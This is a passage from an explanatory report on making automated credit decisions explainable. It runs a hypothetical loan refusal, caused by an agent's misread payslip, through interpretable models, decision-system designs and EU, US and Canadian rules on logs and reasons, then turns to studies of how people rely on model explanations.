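The claim about faithfulness depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation agrees with the scoring model for 90% of applicants, it is wrong about the other 10%, and no applicant can tell which group she is in. But the bank can also query the scoring model itself and truthfully tell the applicant that she would have scored 0.09 with an income of €2,900, although this leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin's point therefore rules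 out a complete explanation that is simpler than the model, but the bank can still answer narrower questions truthfully.

One of her examples for the claim about accuracy is COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors and that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The machine learning method CORELS produced a model with only three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida.

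The bank could use an explainable boosting machine (EBM) for the loan decision. An EBM learns a separate curve for each input, then reads one value off each curve and adds them up. It can also include curves for a few pairs of inputs. The table uses invented numbers and leaves out the applicant's other inputs, which add nothing to the total in this example.

| Part of the score | Without overtime | With overtime |
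|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.75 | −2.75 |
| Income (€2,400 or €2,900) | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Missed payments | +0.53 | +0.53 |
| Total, t | −1.82 | −2.32 |
| Probability of default, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) | 0.14 | 0.09 |

These numbers are the model's actual calculation, so a second run gives the same reasons. The bank can also read the effect of a correction off the income curve, which it could not do with a Shapley value.

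### How much accuracy it costs

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables, using 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times out of eleven. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the standings at the end of October 2026 in *TabAbax*, a report on their own model. The last column below is calculated from the ratings.

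| Rival, and settings | EBM's rating | Rival's rating | Expected wins for the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, both with default settings | 1,192 | 1,209 | 47% |
| LightGBM, both tuned and combined from several versions | 1,254 | 1,411 | 29% |
| Kumo-Tabular with default settings, EBM tuned and combined | 1,254 | 1,957 | 2% |

Rudin's claim covers models like XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. It holds with default settings, where the gap between these models and the EBM is well within the margin of error, but the EBM falls behind once developers tune both.

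The claim does not hold in a comparison with Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model for tables. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports slightly later standings in which another foundation model leads with 1,998. Such models appeared after Rudin wrote. They learn from large numbers of tables, many of them artificial, and then make predictions on a new table without further training. The bank would give the model its records of earlier borrowers together with the new application. It would then have more to store, because the score depends on those records as well as on the model's weights. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that estimates the curves of an additive model like the EBM.

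A bank cannot settle the question from the TabArena leaderboard alone. Elo counts how often a model wins but not by how much, so a model that is slightly better on every dataset gets a very high rating. TabArena also leaves out data with trends over time, which loan data can have.

Rudin's claim also covers whole projects, in which people improve the data as they go. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. A leaderboard with fixed datasets can't measure this benefit, though one project is weak evidence that it is common.

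Choosing an interpretable model also takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes such as default, so the bank would have to try several. Methods that search for especially simple models took much longer to train.

Rudin's argument is harder to make for text and images. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), neural networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, while additive models stay competitive on tables, particularly small ones. The loan agent reads payslips, which three rules or a handful of curves can't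 do, so the agent would remain as opaque as before even if its scoring model were readable.

### Keeping the policy out of the model

With a separate limit, the credit committee can state its policy as a number and give a reason for it. If the bank had instead trained a single model on its past approvals and refusals, the model's weights would have reflected both the risk of default and the bank's willingness to take risks, and the committee could not have changed either without retraining the model.

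Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €1,000 and a default costs it €9,000. If the probability of default is p, the bank can expect to earn

1,000 × (1 − p) − 9,000 × p = 1,000 − 10,000p

euros on average, which is positive when p is below 0.10. At 0.14 the bank would expect to lose €400, and at 0.09 it would expect to earn €100. A critic can dispute the €9,000 without knowing anything about the scoring model.

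Separation also makes it easier to consider facts that aren't on the form. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to weigh it themselves, and that many judges may not know this. A loan officer who learns that the applicant has just signed a better-paid contract has the same problem if he doesn't know what the score covers. The bank could write a rule that sends such cases to a senior colleague.

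A fixed limit is arbitrary in its own way, since it treats scores of 0.099 and 0.101 differently although no scoring model is that precise. The score itself still needs an explanation.

### Letting the language model read and a rule decide

For small loans, the bank might replace the scoring model with a simple rule that refuses anyone who earns less than €2,500 a month. The language model would only copy the income from the payslip into the form, and ordinary code would apply the rule.

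If the payslip shows €2,640 but the model enters €2,400, the code refuses the application, and the bank explains that the applicant's income of €2,400 is below the minimum of €2,500. This explanation is complete, because the rule considers nothing else, and faithful, because the code made exactly that comparison. The refusal is still wrong, since the income on the payslip is above the minimum.

The opaque step is now the model's reading of the payslip. The bank may never find out why the model misread a figure, but anyone can see the error by looking at the payslip. A score of 0.14 can't be checked this way, because no document shows what it should have been. To make checking easy, the system should store the document, page and position of each figure, and show the loan officer that part of the payslip next to the number on the form.

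Software can do some of the checking. It could reject any income figure that is not on the payslip, which would catch this error unless €2,400 also appeared there. But it would not have caught the missing overtime in the original case, because the basic pay was on the payslip. And if the software that converts scans into text has misread the figure, the check will compare the model's entry with the misread figure.

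Using fewer fields reduces the chance of an error. Rudin notes that if people make a typing error in 1% of the entries on a COMPAS questionnaire, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one. With n independent entries, the share containing an error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 73% for 130 entries, 10% for ten and 3% for three. The bank should measure its agent's error rate on a sample of its own payslips.

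This design works best when the fields are facts that someone can point to on a page. If the form has a field for "stable income" and the model enters "no", the rule's explanation is still complete and faithful, but the applicant learns little from it. The model has made the real decision, and the payslip has no figure to check it against. An architect should give such questions to a person or treat the model's answers as judgements that need testing.

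### Steps that produce the record as they run

Some decisions need judgement at several points, and a few rules will not cover them. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a design for such cases called Cognitive Core. It builds each decision from nine types of step: retrieve, classify, investigate, verify, challenge, reflect, deliberate, govern and generate. Each type has fixed output fields. For example, a verify step must list the rules it checked and any violations.

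A language model can choose many of the steps, but ordinary code enforces part of the order. Once the model has written up its decision, a challenge step must look for the strongest objections. A govern step then assigns one of four levels of review. The decision takes effect at the two lower levels, with some cases spot-checked, but waits for a person at the two higher levels. The software records every output and the reason for choosing each next step in a hash-chained log, so nobody has to piece the sequence together afterwards.

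Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against health insurers that had refused to pay for treatment. He compared it with two simpler systems that received the same documents and instructions in one or two prompts. He reports 10 correct decisions for Cognitive Core and 6 and 5 for the other two, but the case-by-case results in his paper add up to 9, 5 and 4.

Both of Cognitive Core's errors went to a person for review. Seck considers this more important than its accuracy, because none of the other systems' errors did. However, his results show that Cognitive Core held 7 of the 11 cases for review. Seven cases chosen at random would include both errors 38% of the time. The other systems had no way to request a review.

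Another reason for caution is that Seck chose the cases to expose the failures that his design addresses. His software also uses a more capable model by default for four of the nine step types, while the simpler systems ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. Cognitive Core took five to eleven minutes on each case for which he reports a time, including one loan modification, while the simpler systems took 12 to 83 seconds.

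Each step is a call to a language model, so the reasons recorded in its output fields raise the same doubts as any other rationale from a model. Later steps also receive the accumulated material from earlier ones, so something in a document could affect the decision without appearing in the fields that are supposed to explain it.

An architect could block this route by giving the deciding step only those fields. The record would then meet the completeness condition of Jia and colleagues by design, because nothing else could influence the decision. The bank already does this when a rule makes the decision from the extracted income. However, the deciding step then misses anything the fields omit, such as an employer's handwritten note that the overtime is permanent.

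### Tying an answer to its sources

A system can also require the model to cite a retrieved passage for each statement. The loan agent would then have to name the guideline paragraph that excludes overtime. Ordinary code can confirm that this paragraph exists in the version the agent retrieved, and a person can judge whether it supports the statement. Neither check shows that the paragraph affected the decision.

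In one of Seck's test cases, a patient had not met the insurer's conditions for treatment and no other rule overrode them. Both simpler systems recognised that the conditions were unmet but still overturned the insurer's refusal, one of them after writing a structured analysis of about 19,000 characters. An auditor who checked only whether the analysis matched the documents would have missed the problem.

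The bank can test the cited paragraph, like any other input, by changing it. If the bank changes a test copy to read "includes overtime" but the agent still enters €2,400 in most runs and cites the same paragraph, the citation explains very little. Young's experiments with hints suggest that a model may also use a passage without citing it, so a list of accurate citations can still omit a passage that affected the decision.

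### Placing these designs in a whole system

Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, drew on 11 published sources to divide such a system into ten responsibilities. Applied to the loan, they might look like this:

| Responsibility | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Business and solution design | The credit committee's policy, and who may overrule a refusal |
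| Client and experience | The loan officer's screen |
| Access, identity and safety control | Sign-in, and the role of each user |
| Agent and workflow orchestration | The loop in which the agent chooses its next step |
| Model access and inference | Calls to the rented language model |
| Enterprise context and knowledge | The income guideline |
| Tool and action runtime | The debt lookup, the scoring model, the refusal letter |
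| Async and event infrastructure | Queues for applications that wait overnight |
| Platform and delivery infrastructure | Servers and software releases |
| Evaluation, observability and improvement | Linking the logs of all the others |

In this architecture, the language model proposes the next step, and conventional software decides whether to carry it out. A research prototype answers questions about the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio and checks planned trades against the fund's limits.

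One question was about a portfolio of four chip makers. The prototype found the emissions per million dollars of revenue for three of them, reported that the revenue of the fourth was missing, and gave a weighted average of 163.59 tonnes for the 80% of the portfolio with data. Anyone with the log can check the sum:

(0.30 × 45.47 + 0.25 × 28.99 + 0.25 × 439.94) / 0.80 = 163.59

Ordinary code, rather than the model, passed these figures from the service that computed them into the calculation. A bank could do the same if it received incomes as data from a payroll provider, which would remove the risk of a misread payslip.

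Code also checks that every number in the model's answer appears in the question or in a result that the system retrieved or computed. Over 21 runs, four drafts failed this check and went back to the model for revision. Like the payslip check, it doesn't verify that a number is the right one.

The researchers then tested whether the system enforced the separation of responsibilities. A signed-in user without permission to compute emissions got no result, and the access gate rejected a forged session. When someone submitted a trade that breached the fund's limits, the system held it. A compliance officer could approve an exception, but the portfolio manager could not. The person who had submitted the trade could not approve one either, even with the right to approve exceptions for others. In the loan case, a similar rule would prevent the agent from confirming its own refusal.

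In a further test, the researchers confirmed that the emissions in the answer matched the service's results and that the agent had no other way to run a calculation. They also checked that the prototype fetched definitions for each question instead of reusing what it had kept from the last one. They had not built the component that links the logs, so they could confirm only that each part kept its own records and passed on a shared identifier.

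These tests show who could make the system act, but not whether an outsider could understand why it gave a particular answer. The researchers designed the prototype around their own boundaries, so it shows that software can enforce those boundaries, but not that they are better than other ways of dividing a system. The tests covered one subject and one language model, with three runs per question, and the prototype recorded approved trades without carrying them out.

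### What each design costs

| Design | Accuracy | Flexibility | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable scoring model | Close to XGBoost with default settings, far behind the best foundation models | Suits tables, not payslips | Preparing inputs and trying several methods |
| Separate policy rule | Depends on the score, and is arbitrary near the limit | Ignores facts that no rule mentions | Setting, approving and recording each limit |
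| Model extracts, rule decides | Depends on how often the model misreads | Works only for facts that fit a field | Defining each field and checking it against documents |
| Typed steps | Uncertain after 11 cases | Can handle more varied cases | Minutes of computing, and a person for many cases |
| Cited sources | A correct citation can accompany a wrong decision | Limits answers to what the system retrieves | Keeping every version and running tests with altered passages |
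| Separate responsibilities | Yu and colleagues did not compare it with other designs | The agent can use only the tools it is given | More connections to maintain; one question took 27 exchanges |

Before the bank commits to a scoring model, it can measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing an interpretable one. Rudin considers a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also suggests a weaker rule, under which anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank could adopt the weaker rule and store the comparison with the model's approval, so that later readers can see how much extra accuracy the committee thought justified the loss of clarity. If the bank buys its scoring model, it may have to demand this comparison in the contract,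 because a vendor that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy.

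## What the law accepts as an explanation

If the applicant complains, a supervisor or a court may have to decide whether the bank has explained its refusal well enough. Some legal rules require records, which mostly go to supervisors, and others require reasons, which go to the person refused. Very few rules cover a model's internal workings.

### The logs that the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events are those relevant to three purposes:

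- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the provider, the organisation that supplies the system, after its release
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, while it operates

A bank that trained its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

Article 12 sets a minimum list of log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The article does not mention scores, model versions or instructions to an agent, so a bank has to work out which events matter for loans. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, recommends logging each inference, giving datasets unique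 identifiers and tracking experiments, so that engineers can trace a model back to its training data. A bank that did this could at least produce the form with the income of €2,400 and the score of 0.14.

The duty might not cover the step that went wrong. The Act exempts some systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment, unless they profile people. If the bank treated its agent as a separate system, it could argue that the agent just copies figures. That argument seems weak for an agent that searches for documents and decides what counts as income, but the bank would be the first to judge whether the exemption applies.

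It is also unclear what the law requires for the loan officer's part in the decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply when people and AI share a decision, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. This is sound engineering advice, but it goes further than the text of Article 12, which expressly requires the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

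Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for a loan decision, because a customer refused in January might not complain until September. Logs held only by the developer of the rented language model are not under the bank's control.

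### Postponed duties and an unfinished standard

None of these logging duties applied to the bank in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The regulation gives the delay of technical standards and national authorities as the reason.

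The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs its loan system in November 2027 and makes no such change could therefore run it for years without the required logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. It is unclear whether replacing the agent's language model would count as a significant design change, and a bank that rents its model may have to replace it quite soon.

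ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging, is meant to fill in the details. According to ISO, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* on 5 June that the document had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. ISO then listed its own standard as "under publication", with up to seven weeks of production work left. European adoption is slower. iTeh's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, from early 2026, gave a planned publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the logging duties begin.

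A company that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, the bank can use the international standard as a design guide but not as proof of compliance.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

People had a right to reasons for automated decisions before the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a company makes such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much the company had to disclose.

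The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that the agency offered only limited explanations, and that the case returned to court when CK tried to have the court's order enforced in Vienna. The Austrian judges then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what explanation the agency owed her and how anyone could verify that it was accurate.

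In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2025), issued on 27 February, the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach a particular result. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this test. The GDPR requires information to be concise and easy to understand, and few customers could use a page of coefficients. The court also rejected complexity as an excuse for saying less. It suggested that a company might satisfy the requirement by telling the person how different data would have changed the result.

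For the refused loan, the court therefore does not require the bank to publish the scoring model's weights, and publishing them would not be a sufficient explanation. The bank might do better with one sentence: "With a monthly income of €2,900, your estimated risk would have been 0.09 and we would have approved the loan." However, this counterfactual explanation covers only the score. The procedure "actually applied" to the applicant's data also included an agent that read her payslips, and an explanation that started with the finished form would omit the step that led to the refusal.

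### How trade secrets count

Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this objection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. A country may not adopt a blanket rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

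This works only if the company has the evidence to hand over. If the language model's developer keeps the chain of thought and gives the bank only a summary, a judge who orders the bank to produce its evidence will get the summary. A signed pointer would at least show the judge what to request from the developer.

### When a person confirms the decision

The CJEU's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment makes it harder for the bank to argue that a loan officer's confirmation meant the refusal was not automated. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The bank produced its own score, so the facts differ, but the reasoning probably also applies to an officer who does little more than click to confirm.

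European data protection authorities have long taken the view that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The decision record can help to show whether a review meets this standard. The bank has a reasonable case that a person decided if the record shows that the officer opened the payslips and overturns one in ten marked refusals, but not if it shows that he confirms hundreds in a row within seconds.

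Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of AI as well as fully automated ones. A person may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" if such a decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the loan, the deployer would have to say that an agent filled in the form.

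It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text. The postponement doesn't affect that date, because it covers only three sections of the Act's third chapter and Article 86 is not in them. But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The exemption for older systems could also block the right, because it refers to the whole regulation. A court will have to decide whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

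A borrower may not need the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, because the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive contains a narrower right for borrowers, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026. If automated processing of personal data was part of the creditworthiness assessment, the consumer can ask for a comprehensible explanation of the assessment, state her own view and request a review. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the directive is likely to matter more for consumer loans.

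### Specific reasons in the United States

An American lender that refuses an applicant must tell her why or tell her how to find out. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for a statement of specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. "Your probability of default was above our limit of 0.10" would therefore be unlawful as the only reason, even though it accurately describes what the rule did.

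Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. A lender that scored the age of an applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The interpretations also describe two ways to choose the principal reasons for a refusal based on a score. The lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In the earlier example of Shapley values, these two comparisons gave different main reasons for the applicant's score. If there were only two factors, the lender would list both, but when there are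 20 and the letter names four, the lender's choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

Federal guidance used to go further. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model was no defence. The circular also warned that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation.

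The Bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one on the use of its sample forms and 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives general reasons, such as a policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies, and does not criticise the circular's reading of the law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) says the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or its official interpretations. The group advises consumers' lawyers and has an interest in that conclusion, but it is hard to dispute because the circular mostly quoted rules that are still in force. The practical difference is in enforcement, which the Bureau said it was cutting back, so state authorities and private lawsuits now matter more.

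Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons lenders must give refused applicants. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a practice that looked neutral but harmed a protected group. If a scoring model contained a hidden proxy for birthplace, an applicant relying on the regulation would now find it harder to challenge the result without evidence that the lender intended to discriminate.

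Under Regulation B, the bank would probably send the applicant a letter that gave insufficient income and missed payments as the reasons. The letter would be accurate, because the model did score an income of €2,400. It would not have to mention that figure or the missing overtime, so she might conclude that the bank had considered her full pay and found it too low. Regulation B also generally requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after they notify her of the decision. If the bank complied, the applicant could still have a lawyer demand the form a year later.

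### What supervisors expect banks to know about their models

Bank supervisors ask how a bank tests, approves and monitors its models, a practice called model risk management. The main US document on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Two other agencies issued the same guidance, which is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

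The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out.

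The guidance therefore covers the loan system's scoring model but not its agent, though the bank's general duty to manage its risks still applies to both. An examiner who kept to the guidance could look closely at the approval and testing of the scoring model, which worked as intended, without ever examining the agent that lost the overtime.

Canada's Guideline E-23 instead bases the expected degree of explainability on a model's risk. The guideline, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027 for banks, insurers and other federally supervised financial institutions. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, so it would most likely cover both the scoring model and the agent. The regulator expects institutions to keep an inventory of all their models, including those they buy from others, rate the risk of each, and document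 and monitor it until they retire it.

An inventory like this would show which version of the scoring model was in use on the day of the refusal and who had approved it. The applicant gets nothing directly from it, because the guideline governs what the bank shows its supervisor.

### Apple Card

An inquiry in New York tested how useful such records are when customers suspect discrimination. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. He wrote that customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, had set the limits.

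The New York State Department of Financial Services published its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* in March 2021, after analysing data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, reading the bank's records and interviewing customers who had complained. For the complaints the department examined, the bank could identify the factors behind each person's credit limit, such as credit score, income, existing debts and missed payments. The department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women, either deliberate or through the effects of the bank's policies, but it faulted customer service and transparency.

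The bank could therefore explain why a customer had received her limit. But many customers asked why their limit was lower than their husband's, and the bank could not explain that with a list of factors from one file. It would have had to compare the two files, and privacy rules limit what it can tell one spouse about the other. Lenders may assess each spouse's own credit history, although many couples assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same limit. Someone who has mostly used a partner's card as an authorised user may have a much shorter history than their partner.

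The bank's reasons also came late, when a regulator made them public 16 months after the first complaints. American law had not clearly required the bank to give them earlier. A lender must state its reasons when it refuses an application or a request for a higher limit, but a woman who had accepted a card with a low limit had received neither kind of refusal.

The finding is good evidence about discrimination in the legal sense, because the department could examine the whole group. It does not show that each limit was sensible. Outsiders cannot check the analysis because the applicants' data are not public, so customers who distrusted the bank had to rely on the department.

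Goldman Sachs had stored enough information to explain individual decisions to an investigator, but its customer service staff could not explain those decisions to customers. A bank can avoid this by connecting its explanation service to the screens its customer service staff use, and by deciding in advance what staff may disclose.

### Which of the four questions the rules answer

The table assumes the refused applicant could rely on each of these rules, although no bank would be subject to all of them for the same loan.

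| Rule | Questions about the refusal that it helps to answer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | What happened? In part, under which versions? | Applies to credit from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What part did AI play? Why this decision? | In force, but perhaps not yet usable |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Why this output? | In force for automated decisions |
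| Regulation B | Why this output? | In force |
| US model-risk guidance | Under which versions and authority, for the scoring model? | Current, but not binding |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Under which versions and authority? | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 |

None of these rules requires the bank to explain the computation inside the model that produced the score. The AI Act comes closest by letting outside assessors, known as notified bodies, ask for access to the trained model and its parameters if other means of checking a system have failed. But credit scoring systems do not go through such an assessment, because their providers check compliance themselves. A market surveillance authority can demand source code as a last resort, which would show how the bank's software calls the scoring model but not what the weights do.

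The ordinary right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR would help this applicant more than any rule about explanations. It lets her ask for a copy of her personal data, whether or not a person made the decision. The form would show a monthly income of €2,400. She earns €2,900 with overtime, so she would see the mistake at once, and Article 16 allows her to have inaccurate data corrected. If the bank replied that €2,400 was her correct basic pay, the dispute would rightly be about its income guideline instead.

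### Does a right to explanation exist, and is it useful?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties of their own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that Article 15(1)(h) entitles people only to a general account of how a system works. On that reading, a bank could send every applicant the same leaflet. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

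The Dun & Bradstreet judgment largely settled this in favour of Selbst and Powles. It requires a company to explain how it used a particular person's data to reach a particular result, so a leaflet would no longer be enough. But the judgment concerns automated decisions, and it does not address how a customer without technical help could discover that an explanation is false.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They doubted that a right to explanation would help people much even if it existed, because it relies on individuals having the time and knowledge to use it, and because many harms affect groups in ways that no single case reveals. The Apple Card case supports the second point, since neither Hansson nor his wife could have tested for discrimination with only their own two files.

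The withdrawn American circular contains the best reply. It cites court decisions for the claim that lenders are less likely to discriminate when they know they will have to explain themselves, and it adds that reasons let people correct mistakes when a lender has acted on wrong information. The first claim is plausible, but the circular offers no data for it. The refused loan is a good example of the second, because nobody at the bank knew about the missing overtime, and the applicant could have pointed it out if the bank had told her which income it had used.

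Detecting patterns across many applicants requires access to many files. If public bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination need the documentation that companies keep under the amended AI Act for their work, they can obtain it through the market surveillance authority. Such a body could compare the agent's forms with the payslips of thousands of applicants and see whether the agent leaves out overtime more often for some groups than for others, if the bank has kept both the forms and the payslips.

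## What explanations do for the people who read them

Whether an explanation works depends on what the reader wants to do with it, and each aim needs its own test. A bank, for example, can give every reason the law requires without helping the people who read them.

| Aim | In the loan case | What an experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model | An engineer predicts how a higher income would change the score | How close people's guesses come to the model's outputs |
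| Rely on the system only when it is right | The officer confirms correct refusals and stops wrong ones | How often people accept right outputs, and how often wrong ones |
| Find an error | The officer notices that the form leaves out the overtime | How many known errors people find |
| Contest a result | The applicant gets her income corrected | How many wrong decisions people manage to overturn |

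*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. Someone who accepts eight out of ten wrong predictions has an overreliance of 80%. Rejecting correct predictions is called underreliance.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

If a scoring model is simple enough to read, its formula is a perfectly faithful explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the formula helps people. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model with either two features or eight, and every version predicted practically the same price. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the predicted price.

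In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model's formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula, although following the model would have made them more accurate.

To test whether people notice a model's mistakes, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. People who saw the model's formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who didn't. A second experiment with 750 people found the same result.

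The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared among participants who also saw a note that the apartment was unusual. In the third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

A readable scoring model can therefore be useful to the engineer, but this does not mean that the loan officer's screen should show every curve. The officer might study the income curve and never check whether the income figure is correct. However, the participants were laypeople doing a short task, and an officer who uses the same model for years may learn to read it quickly.

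### Explanations on top of AI advice

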